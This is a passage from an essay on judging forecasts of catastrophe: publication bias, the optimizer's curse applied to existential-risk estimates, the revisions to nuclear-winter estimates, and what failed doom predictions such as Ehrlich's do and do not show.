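|X − μ| ≥ (1 + S²/σ²) × √c

where μ is the prior mean, σ is the standard deviation of the prior, S is the standard error of the study and c is the cost of publication. In the example √c is half a metre and the bracket equals 2, so the estimate has to be at least 1 metre from the prior mean. With a standard error of 2 metres instead of 1, it would have to be 2.5 metres away, because a less precise study has to be more surprising to change the plan by the same amount.

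This rule makes the journal useful, but the papers it publishes are misleading as a set. If the right height is 5.5 metres, the studies are correct on average, but the published estimates average about 6.1 metres because most of them are above 6. If the right height is 5 metres, the errors in the published estimates cancel out on average, but every one of those estimates is wrong by at least a metre, and their 95% confidence intervals contain the right height only 84% of the time.

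Frankel and Kasy prove that if a study's chance of publication depends at all on its estimate, the published estimates will be biased for some true values of the quantity being estimated. A journal can avoid this bias only by ignoring the findings and selecting on something else, such as precision. Some journals do this by accepting a study's plan before anyone has collected the data. But in the example with a right height of 5 metres, 68% of all studies would change the planned height by less than half a metre, and a journal that ignored findings would fill most of its space with them. A journal can instead favour findings that change what people believe, but then some bias is unavoidable.

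Because of the filter, if the town knows that someone did a study and it was never published, that is also evidence for the original plan. A study would go unpublished 68% of the time if 5 metres is right, but only 16% of the time if 7 metres is right, a likelihood ratio of about 4. Readers can seldom use this evidence, because they don't know which studies or attempted refutations went unpublished.

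The rule rewards papers that contradict what people believe, which is not always what earlier papers claimed. In this model, a sound refutation of a forecast of doom is valuable only once the forecast has persuaded people. If hardly anyone believed the forecast, the refutation would change few minds, and the journal should reject it. The forecast itself would deserve the space if its evidence were strong enough to change many minds.

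For yes-or-no decisions, the direction of a result matters too, because only results that would change the decision are worth publishing. A journal that followed Frankel and Kasy's advice would therefore favour alarming results about a danger if the government would otherwise do nothing, and reassuring ones if it already planned to act.

They find one good reason to publish a precise study that confirms the present view. Such a study stops people from overreacting to a later one that is good enough to influence them but not good enough to be reliable. There is less need for it if the later study will settle the question or be so weak that everyone ignores it. By the same reasoning, a careful paper that checks a forecast and finds no mistake could be worth printing where half-convincing rebuttals are likely to follow.

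All of this concerns what journals should do for the public's benefit. Frankel and Kasy leave out what editors and authors want for themselves, so we can't use their model to judge how closely real journals follow the rule.

### Publishing without belief

Philosophers have no data to collect again, so their closest equivalent to a replication is a reply, in which another philosopher works through an argument and usually explains what is wrong with it. A reply that finds nothing wrong has almost no content, whereas a successful replication at least produces new data. The filter in philosophy is therefore probably much stricter than the one Berinsky and colleagues measured. Authors may not mind being criticised, since a paper that nobody replies to is easily forgotten.

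Someone can publish a refutation without believing it. Plakias calls this "publishing without belief". In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, she argues that philosophers have no duty to believe what they publish, though she accepts that most probably do.

Plakias's main argument is that a duty to believe what one publishes would reward overconfidence. Capable philosophers disagree about most questions, and a humble author may take their disagreement as a reason to doubt her own conclusion. The duty would then bar her from publishing, while an arrogant author without such doubts could publish even a worse argument. Plakias imagines Rayna, an insecure philosopher whose adviser persuades her to publish a chapter of her dissertation. Its argument is correct, but Rayna loses what confidence she had in it after several critical replies appear. She keeps defending it because her job depends on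 it.

Several philosophers have objected. Buckwalter argues that people tend to form beliefs in response to evidence, so requiring authors to believe their claims would keep some false ones out of print. Plakias replies that wishful thinking and the act of arguing also influence belief. She cites research on advocacy bias, in which people who have to defend a position become more convinced of it and worse at seeing its flaws. Writing a refutation may therefore lead some authors to believe it.

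Sarıhan objects that an author who doesn't believe her own argument presumably has a reason, and if that reason bears on whether the argument works, she is withholding evidence from her readers. Plakias answers that a paper should be judged by the evidence in it, which is why journals hide authors' names from reviewers. If a reviewer recommends a paper and then learns that its author has just defended the opposite view elsewhere, Plakias thinks the reviewer should be surprised but should not change the recommendation.

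Plakias may be right about what authors owe their readers, but Sarıhan's point still matters to anyone judging whether a refutation works. Whoever invented an objection has probably thought about it longer than anyone else and is well placed to know its weakest step. If she has doubts and leaves them out, readers have to find that step themselves.

Sarıhan and Buckwalter suggest that authors who doubt their own claims should make weaker ones. For example, an author could say that one of an argument's premises needs more support instead of announcing that the argument is refuted. Plakias doubts that this would work, because she expects cautious papers to have less success and get less attention. If she is right, some refutations will sound more confident than their authors are. She also thinks the advice wouldn't help authors like Rayna, who distrust their own judgment and so can't trust their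 estimate of how much to hedge.

A published refutation is therefore only weak testimony. It is some evidence that its author thinks the argument fails, but she may have left out her doubts or talked herself into that view. Ten published refutations of the doomsday argument are also not like ten votes from a panel of experts, because a panel would also record votes in the argument's favour.

Readers can still check the reasoning whatever the author believes, but they depend on her much more for facts. Fleisher, another of Plakias's critics, distinguishes claims offered for debate from claims that readers will take on trust, and says that authors need to believe the second kind but not the first. One of his examples is Nelson, who writes an encyclopedia article after reading only a small part of the work he describes. Plakias thinks that Nelson's fault is carelessness rather than lack of belief,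 and that an expert may debate the same sentence that a student takes on trust. Either way, a reader who can follow a refutation's logic may still rely on its author to describe the original argument correctly.

### Obstacles to publishing a refutation

None of these studies sampled papers on existential risk. They concern genes, medical treatments, imaginary papers in political science, and the ethics of publishing philosophy, so applying them to forecasts of doom is an inference. Replies are not easy to publish anywhere, and the inference could be wrong if refutations of such forecasts are harder to publish than other replies.

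Most philosophy journals accept replies, but generally only to papers they published themselves, and they limit how many they print. Someone who writes a short reply therefore often has only one journal to send it to. Editors may also ask the original author to review the reply. That author has a reason to recommend rejection, but one who wants to publish an answer also has a reason to recommend acceptance.

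These rules keep out short objections more than ambitious ones. A critic can usually avoid them by writing the objection up as a full article with its own thesis, which any journal can consider. This may lead critics to claim more than they would in a two-page note, since it is easier to write a full article arguing that an argument fails than one arguing that its third step needs another premise.

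Referees may also prefer safe papers to bold ones. Good evidence for this is harder to find, but Frankel and Kasy's formula gives one reason why it might be sensible. If the town in the earlier example were more certain about its 5 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre instead of one metre, a study would have to differ from the plan by 2.5 metres before it was worth publishing. The American Economic Association's article about the model, *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), applies this to settled questions, where a paper with a radically different result "is going to have to justify itself". The same caution would keep out weak forecasts of doom that contradict a well-supported consensus, making refutations less necessary. It gives much less protection when experts are very unsure, as they are about many existential risks, and surprising papers on both sides can get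 through.

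## Are the most alarming estimates usually too high?

An estimate of catastrophic risk can be alarming because the risk is large or because the estimate is wrong, and the number alone doesn't show which. If someone estimates many risks with some random error, and readers pay most attention to the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, even if nobody involved was biased. How much too high depends on the size of the errors, and people disagree about that so widely for existential risks that an estimate of 10% could reasonably shrink to 1% or to 1 in 100,000.

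### Picking the largest of several estimates

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out over many repetitions. The errors on the chosen option don't average out, though, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked.

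In a simple case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, it would be too high by about 2.

The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, the best option ranks first 73% of the time, and the expected overestimate falls to 0.54. If they are three units apart, it is only 0.07. The paper that named the curse originally reported much lower figures, 0.22 and 0.00, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

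Picking the highest estimate may still be the right decision. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the only mistake is to expect too much from that choice. One of his readers compares this to contractors bidding for a job, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and will lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Something similar happens in medical research, where a result has to be statistically significant before anyone calls it a discovery. Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, simulated studies of an exposure that raises the odds of a disease by 10%. Among studies with 250 people in each group, the typical estimate in those that reached significance was a 51% increase. With 1,000 people in each group, it was 23%. A later study should therefore find a smaller effect even if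 the first researchers did everything properly. Ioannidis also cites a review in which later work had contradicted the findings, or shown them to be exaggerated, for a quarter of the most-cited clinical trials and five out of six of the most-cited epidemiological studies.

Forecasts of doom become famous partly because they are extreme, so we should expect later estimates to be lower. Someone will probably publish the lower figure as a refutation. This would happen even if journals did not favor papers that contradict earlier ones and readers made no mistakes.

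A danger can be real even if a second estimate of it is lower than the first. Every effect in Ioannidis's simulation was real. He also warns that researchers who plan a follow-up study around an inflated effect will make the study too small, and may then wrongly conclude that there is no effect. First estimates can also be slightly too low, for example when a discovery comes only after a large amount of evidence has built up.

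### Correcting an estimate of 10%

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for such values, as the town did when it planned its sea wall. An example on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell shows how much difference this can make. Suppose men are 69 inches tall on average, with a standard deviation of 3 inches, and you measure two men, Allan and Bob, with a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 inches. You get 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. Your best guesses should then be 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob, because the measurements are too imprecise to justify moving far from the average.

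Errors in estimates of existential risk are more like factors than like inches, since people multiply several uncertain numbers together to get them. It therefore makes sense to use a log scale, on which 10% is −1 and one in a million is −6. If both the true risks and the errors follow a normal distribution on that scale, the correction is

corrected value = prior mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − prior mean)

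where τ is the spread of the true risks and σ is the spread of the errors, both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The fraction in square brackets is the weight that the estimate deserves. It is close to 1 if the errors are small compared with the real differences between risks, and close to 0 if they are large.

Suppose someone estimates a risk at 10%, and your prior is centred on one in a million with a τ of 1. The estimate is five orders of magnitude above the prior. If σ is 2, the weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the corrected value is only one order of magnitude above the prior, at 1 in 100,000. If σ is 0.5, the weight is 0.8 and the corrected value is four orders of magnitude above the prior, at 1%. The table shows the corrected values for the same 10% estimate under other assumptions.

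| Prior centred on | τ | σ | Weight | 10% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 in 2,500 |

These figures are medians. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the average instead, which is higher because the risk might turn out to be far above the median. The average is about 1 in 12,000 in the first row, eight times the median, and about 1.7% in the third row.

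Suppose a second team independently estimates the same risk, with errors of the same size as the first team's. The new estimate would be below 10% about 97% of the time under the first row's assumptions, and about 93% of the time under the third row's. The likelihood ratio is only 1.04, so learning only that someone has published a lower estimate barely helps us tell which row is right. The size of the drop is much more informative. A second estimate of 3% would be quite plausible under the third row's assumptions, while one of 1 in 10 million would be nearly impossible.

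The formula doesn't include the number of other risks the estimate was compared with. If the prior and the error sizes are right, correcting every estimate with it removes the curse, however long the list. The pseudonymous blogger titotal tested this with simulated charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Half of the charities had estimates with errors four times as wide as the others, although they were no better on average. The highest raw estimate belonged to one of these speculative charities 93% of the time. The choice between the best-looking charity of each kind was right about 30% of the time before the correction and 75% of the time after it. The correction can therefore change which option ranks first, but only if some estimates are less reliable than others.

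In a simulation the programmer knows the prior, but one for existential risks is much harder to find. Jim Buhler, commenting on a later post by titotal, pointed out that people can compare a new health intervention with many earlier ones, most of which were not extraordinarily effective. He doubted that we have a similar expectation that covers both health interventions and efforts to prevent extinction. The risks themselves pose a similar problem, since there is no record of past human extinctions. In the table, moving the centre of the prior from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 raises the corrected risk by a factor of 40, so someone who starts from 1 in a million has already assumed a large part of the answer.

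### A simulation of a hundred threats

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, tried to work out how large the curse might be for existential risks. It is a blog post rather than a peer-reviewed paper, and titotal warns readers not to trust it blindly.

The simulation gives each of 100 threats a true probability of causing human extinction. The probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2, starting at 1 in 10 million, so 90% of the threats have a true risk below one in a million, 9% are between one in a million and 1 in 100,000, and so on. An imaginary researcher then estimates each risk with an error that is as likely to be too high as too low. About 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Finally, the researcher picks out the threat with the highest estimate.

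In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the researcher typically believed the top threat had about a 1% chance of destroying humanity when its real chance was about one in a million. The median overestimate was by a factor of between 50,000 and 60,000.

titotal then changed the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Median overestimate of the top threat |
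|---|---|
| None | 50,000 to 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | about a million times |
| Exponent of 4, so that large risks are rarer | not much different |
| Exponent of 1.5, so that large risks are more common | lower, but still large |
| Errors of one order of magnitude instead of two | roughly 100 times smaller |
| Errors of three orders of magnitude | roughly 100 times larger |
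| Researcher underestimates every threat by a factor of 1,000 on average | still about 10 times or more |

The overestimate disappeared when titotal combined several favourable assumptions: only ten threats, errors of one order of magnitude, a much greater share of large risks and a strong bias towards optimism. Combining the opposite assumptions made the top estimate a trillion times too high.

It is unclear how many threats to count. *The Precipice*, the 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives estimates for about ten. titotal argues that threats people briefly considered and dismissed should count too, because a different mistake could have put one of them at the top of the list. That is reasonable, but a five-minute dismissal may not involve the same sort of error as an estimate based on years of study.

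In another version, half of the threats were well grounded, with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were speculative, with errors of two. The true risks came from the same distribution. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was really about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal compares this with Ord's estimate, in his book, that the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war. If Ord thought his AI estimate was much less certain than his nuclear one, he could consistently conclude that nuclear war was the bigger risk. titotal doesn't claim that he should, since that depends on how certain he is about each estimate.

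### Are the errors really that large?

The first commenter to object, dan.pandori, thought titotal's parameters fully explained the result. The true risks in the simulation mostly fall within two orders of magnitude, while the errors cover about eight. He thought the real difference between the most and least dangerous threats was much more than a factor of 100. In the earlier formula, the simulation has a τ of only about 0.43 and a σ of 2, so an estimate should get a weight of less than 5%, and a ranking based on such estimates will naturally be mostly noise.

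In reply, titotal reran the simulation with an exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run, the true risks now covered seven orders of magnitude, and the estimate for the top threat was still about 10,000 times too high. Over many runs, the median overestimate was a factor of more than 100.

The rerun shows that the effect doesn't depend on one narrow choice of numbers, but the effect is much smaller than originally claimed. Dividing 10% by 100 instead of 50,000 leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction, which would still be very serious, rather than 1 in 500,000, which would worry few people.

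titotal based the size of the errors on surveys. In one of them, described in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. At least some of those answers must be wrong by a huge factor. But the spread of answers to a survey isn't the same as the error in a well-known estimate. It may be too large, because it includes people who had barely thought about the question, or too small, because everyone could be making the same mistake. Ord told readers that his figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. If he succeeded, his σ is well below 2, but his intention is not evidence that he did.

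Jack_S, another commenter, objected that titotal had left out genuinely large threats by assumption. This is true of the default settings, which give each threat a 1 in 100,000 chance of a true risk above 1%, so there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the hundred is that dangerous. titotal had chosen the minimum risk of 1 in 10 million to make the top estimates look realistic, and says that changing it doesn't affect the size of the overestimate, which is correct as long as the errors stay the same. However, a similar list of estimates could come from much larger true risks and much smaller errors. A list shows only the combined spread of the two, and the size of the curse depends on how much of that spread is error. titotal remarks that the simulated list looks like one that someone might post on an effective altruist forum, but for this reason the resemblance is not evidence for the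 model.

titotal accepts that the power law is the most likely place for the argument to go wrong. Earthquakes, war deaths and asteroid impacts all roughly follow power laws, often with exponents between 2 and 3. But those patterns compare small earthquakes with large ones, whereas the simulation compares earthquakes with wars and engineered diseases. Nobody has data on how the chance of extinction varies between kinds of threat.

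### Sixteen people who agree

Jack_S also complained that nobody in the model updates on evidence. Early estimates of the risk from AI may have been little more than guesses, but people have since seen what AI systems can do, and he thinks some of the early predictions have come true. This evidence should reduce the errors. In the post itself, titotal had already argued that it doesn't reduce them enough. A drug company can run more trials until its estimate settles, but no trial directly measures the probability of extinction. titotal also cites a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which few participants changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading one another.

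The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from a single experiment. titotal found no one who makes a similar adjustment to estimates of existential risk, where there are no such experiments. Someone might still lower a first guess from 20% to 5% out of modesty, though probably not by the right amount.

The most important disagreement may be over whether the people who worry about a threat reached that view independently. Suppose sixteen people each estimate a risk with an error of two orders of magnitude, and their estimates average 10% on a log scale. If their errors are independent, the average has an error of 2 divided by the square root of 16, or half an order of magnitude. With the prior from the first example, 10% then becomes 1%, whereas a single person's estimate of 10% would become 1 in 100,000. If half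 of the variance in their errors comes from mistakes that all sixteen share, the result is about 1 in 25,000, which is 250 times lower than if their errors were independent.

titotal thinks the errors are largely shared. The researchers who rank existential risks know one another and read the same books, and the community had strong views on AI long before anyone published a ranking. If an early estimate was far too high, later ones could have copied the mistake. People with high estimates might also be keener to recruit others, while those with low estimates leave. Even someone who only ever estimates one risk may not escape, since people ask about that risk because others have already ranked it highly.

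Jack_S finds this hard to believe. He points out that computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and academics in China, come from quite different intellectual backgrounds. He thinks most of them were persuaded by arguments, often before anyone had put numbers on the risk. titotal acknowledges that concern about nuclear war would be harder to explain as one community's mistake.

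Neither of them has measured how much of the error is shared. titotal's account of how the belief spread is speculative, and the overestimate would stay near 50,000 times only if that account explained most of the agreement between experts.

It may still make sense to work on the threat with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is far too high. The commenter MaxReith noted that this threat is still the best choice when all the estimates are equally unreliable. If some estimates are more reliable than others, a better-understood threat may deserve to come first. Jack_S adds that an uncertain but very high estimate is a good reason to do more research, because the answer could change what many people work on. titotal thinks that nuclear war and engineered diseases would be worth preventing even if they had almost no chance of killing everyone.

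### What happened to nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is one of the few alarming predictions that researchers have returned to over several decades. The idea is that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth for long enough to ruin harvests. No nuclear war has tested it, but we can compare the published estimates to see how they changed.

The best-known early estimate came from a 1983 paper in *Science* nicknamed TTAPS, after the initials of Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower average land temperatures by roughly 30 to 40 °C, to between −15 and −25 °C. They also thought that 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring land temperatures below freezing. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or nearby warm oceans, and they recognised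 that the oceans would soften the cooling.

In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model, which included the warming effect of the oceans and let rain remove some of the smoke, put summer cooling over northern land nearer to 10 °C than to 35 °C. This result became known as "nuclear autumn". They still expected serious harm to agriculture, but now thought the most apocalyptic outcomes were very unlikely.

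Up to this point, the history fits the optimizer's curse well, because the estimate that made the headlines was extreme and a better model reduced it within three years. But later simulations again produced severe cooling. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot with a modern climate model. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The global average temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C for several years and was still about 4 °C lower after a decade. Summer temperatures fell by more than 20 °C across large parts of North America and by more than 30 °C across much of Eurasia, which is close to what TTAPS had calculated. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated the same amount of soot in a second model and again found freezing summers across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

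The later models agree about what 150 million tonnes of soot would do, but the researchers chose that amount before running them and didn't test whether a war would put that much into the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed too low to have a lasting effect on the climate. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulated fire was too short, and the Los Alamos group defended its work. The US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and treated the amount of material that would burn and the height its smoke would reach as major uncertainties.

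The later climate models that agree with each other are also less independent than they look. Toon was an author of both the 1983 and 2019 papers, and Robock of both the 2007 and 2019 papers. If they have overestimated the soot, a better climate model won't reveal the error.

One famous case can't show how alarming estimates usually fare, and this one gives some support to both sides. The first estimate of the cooling was soon lowered, but Thompson and Schneider's lower estimate was not reliable either, and evidence published after 1986 indicated that the cooling could last for a decade. For a given amount of soot, estimates of the cooling have changed by a factor of about three, far less than the estimates in titotal's simulation. Physicists can calculate how soot absorbs sunlight and check their models against volcanic eruptions, but they have no comparable way to calculate or check the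 probability that a nuclear winter would kill everyone.

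## What do past failed predictions of doom show?

Many people argue that doomsayers have always been wrong, so today's doomsayers are wrong too. When the biologist Paul Ehrlich died in March 2026, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) called him "never right but never in doubt", and the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) described disasters he had predicted that never happened.

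The failed predictions people remember are evidence that forecasters of doom are unreliable only if those predictions are a fair sample of past warnings. The failures also have to be unlikely if the forecasters knew what they were talking about. And if one of the forecasts had come true, someone would have to be alive to notice.

Reason's obituary also lists other people's failed predictions, such as the 1970 prediction by Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, that 75 to 80% of animal species would be extinct by 1995. Lists like this are easy to compile, but they include only failures, so we can't use them to work out what share of warnings failed.

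In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting against a minor or nonexistent danger, and judged that only four were false alarms. Irish Environment names the four as US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. According to Dialogue Earth, there was evidence of a real risk in about a third of the cases, and in another third nobody yet knew whether the risk was real. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that Hansen and colleagues had used questionable criteria and had called many highly uncertain risks real. If he is right, well over four of the cases could be false alarms. Even so, uncertainty about a risk does not show that the critics were right to call it a false alarm.

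Those cases involve food additives and crop diseases rather than the end of civilisation, so the figures don't apply to forecasts of doom. Lists of warnings that people wrongly ignored have the opposite defect, because they leave out false alarms. Hansen and Tickner say in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings are of this sort, so we can't use those reports to estimate how often warnings are right either.

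### Twenty forecasts that all fail

Suppose we had a complete list of twenty forecasts, and all of them had failed. What this would show depends on how confident the forecasters were. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 50% chance happen about half the time, events she gives a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, and so on. If twenty calibrated forecasters each gave a probability of p, and their forecasts are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is (1 − p)^20. The last column of the table compares this with the chance in a world where there was never any danger, so that every forecast was certain to fail.

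| Probability in each forecast | Chance that all twenty fail if calibrated | Likelihood ratio in favour of no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about 1,000,000 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 10% | 12% | 8 |
| 5% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 82% | 1.2 |

If twenty predicted disasters all failed to occur, that would discredit forecasters who had given each one a 50% chance, but it would be unsurprising if they had given each one 5%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the 5% forecasts were calibrated or that there was no danger would still see about a 26% chance that they were calibrated.

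The forecasts also have to be independent. If twenty people each give the same famine a 50% chance, there is a 50% chance that all twenty forecasts fail, because they succeed or fail together. Many of Ehrlich's predictions depended on the same belief, that population growth would outpace food and resources. When that belief turned out to be wrong, the predictions failed together, so a dozen of them are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent mistakes.

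A record of failed forecasts also doesn't reduce the chance that the next one comes true to zero. Suppose we began by thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. After twenty failures in twenty attempts, the chance that the next forecast comes true is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. This starting assumption is generous to doomsayers, and someone who began with a lower opinion of them would end up well below 4.5%. But a 4.5% chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe would be very bad news, so the record of failure is much less reassuring than it sounds. The calculation also assumes that the next forecast is of the same kind as the earlier ones. A forecast about a new danger, from people using different evidence, may be better or worse than the old ones, and the earlier failures are little help in judging which.

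### Famine by 1980 and even odds by 1998

Ehrlich's best-known forecast is at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968). A review, Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969), quotes the original wording, which predicted famines "in the 1970s" and said that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". In a revised edition copyrighted 1971, Ehrlich changed the period to "the 1970s and 1980s". The Los Angeles Times presents a version naming both decades as the opening of the 1968 book, which makes the original forecast look less specific than it was.

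Ehrlich's prediction that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people failed with either date. Famines in those decades killed a few million people in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia. Ehrlich had also said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but Reason reports that the rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. It also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. A prediction that gives a number and a date and allows no exceptions is easy to test. Ehrlich stated his famine prediction as a certainty, so its failure alone shows that he was far too confident.

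The book also contains three scenarios, which are not predictions in this sense. The worst ends in 1980 with a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. Counting each scenario as a failed forecast would be unfair. Still, Fifth Estate notes that even the most cheerful one assumed that perhaps half a billion people would starve, which suggests that Ehrlich expected mass starvation.

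Paul Ehrlich's most ridiculed remark is weaker evidence than his famine forecast. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said in a 1971 speech that he would "take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) dates the remark to 1970. Even money means a 50% chance, so England's survival is only twice as likely if it was never in danger as if Ehrlich was right. The remark is absurd mainly because he had so little reason to say 50%, which people could have pointed out at the time.

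In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that $1,000 worth of five metals would cost more in 1990, after inflation. The price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Yet even a RealClearMarkets article that calls Ehrlich wicked concedes that he would have done much better if the bet had run from 1970 to 1980, when the prices of almost all minerals shot up. A bet has the great advantage of clear terms, but the result of a single bet can depend on when it starts.

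The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who warned about nuclear war, made a dated prediction in his essay "The Future of Mankind". As The Japan Times (2016) summarises it, by the end of the twentieth century there would be an end to human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. UnHerd, which dates the passage to 1950, points out that none of these happened. Russell had made an exception for something "unforeseeable", and the peaceful end of the Cold War might qualify, but an exception that wide would excuse almost any failed forecast.

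Eight years later, Russell stated a risk instead. He gave the human race an even chance of still existing in forty years, according to an Associated Press report of 18 February 1958 reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958). That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.7% a year. Survival to 1998 was only twice as probable with no risk as with Russell's figure, so someone who gave each view a 50% credence should have lowered their credence in Russell's figure to about 33% in 1998. People who cite the remark as a failed prediction are treating a 50% chance of extinction as a certainty.

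### Warnings that lead people to act

Sometimes a forecast fails because people believed it and acted on it. Ozone depletion is the standard example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and most of the ozone layer is still there.

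The evidence that Molina and Rowland were right comes from measurements of the steps between CFC emissions and ozone loss. The ozone layer's survival doesn't show it, since the layer would also have survived if CFCs were harmless. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, and research flights two years later found the highest levels of reactive chlorine in the air that had lost its ozone. After countries cut CFC production, atmospheric chlorine peaked and began to fall, and the ozone slowly started to recover. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without any controls on CFCs, in which two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

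The year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent a few hundred billion dollars on repairs, by most estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January. The fault was real, and a hospital computer in Sheffield that still had it miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and didn't have noticeably worse problems.

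This comparison suggests that people could have skipped some of the repairs, or waited to see what broke. It doesn't show that they could have skipped all of them, because the countries that did less also depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. A better test would compare similar organisations that used the same programs but differed in whether they had repaired them.

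When people act on a warning, a quiet outcome doesn't show whether the warning was sound. Suppose the Y2K warning was sound and the repairs had a 90% chance of working. A quiet New Year then had a 90% chance, compared with 100% if the warning was a false alarm, so the likelihood ratio favors a false alarm by only about 1.1. To tell prevention from a false alarm, we need to know whether damage occurred where people acted late or not at all, and whether measurements changed as the forecaster predicted after people acted.

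Anyone whose forecast failed can claim without evidence that the warning worked. One test of that claim is whether the forecaster said in advance what would prevent the disaster, and whether people then did it. Ehrlich can't use this excuse, because he wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The new crops and farming methods that prevented the predicted famines are therefore evidence against his forecast. Russell did name a remedy in 1958, a ban on the hydrogen bomb by America and Russia, but they never banned it. Fear of the bomb may still have made leaders more careful, and warnings like his may have contributed to that fear, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

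Successful prevention makes doomsayers look worse than they were. When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the prediction ends up on the list of those that never came true, and someone who reads the list decades later may not know about the work that prevented the disaster.

### Survival as evidence

If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it, just as Diagoras's drowned sailors could not report that their prayers had failed. How much should this change what we infer from our survival?

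Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives us a false sense of security about natural disasters that would permanently sterilise a planet. Even if such disasters struck the average region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to ask how rare they are would be on a planet that had been lucky so far.

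For most of these dangers, other planets and stars provide evidence that doesn't depend on Earth having survived. If black holes or other exotic objects often swallowed planets, some of our neighbours would be gone, and we might have survived to notice. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune are still there, and astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It would spread at the speed of light, so we could never see it destroy anything else before it reached us. Here Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay is common, few regions of space last long enough for planets to form so late, and most observers should find themselves on older planets. In symbols, the share of observers whose planet formed at time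 t is proportional to

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

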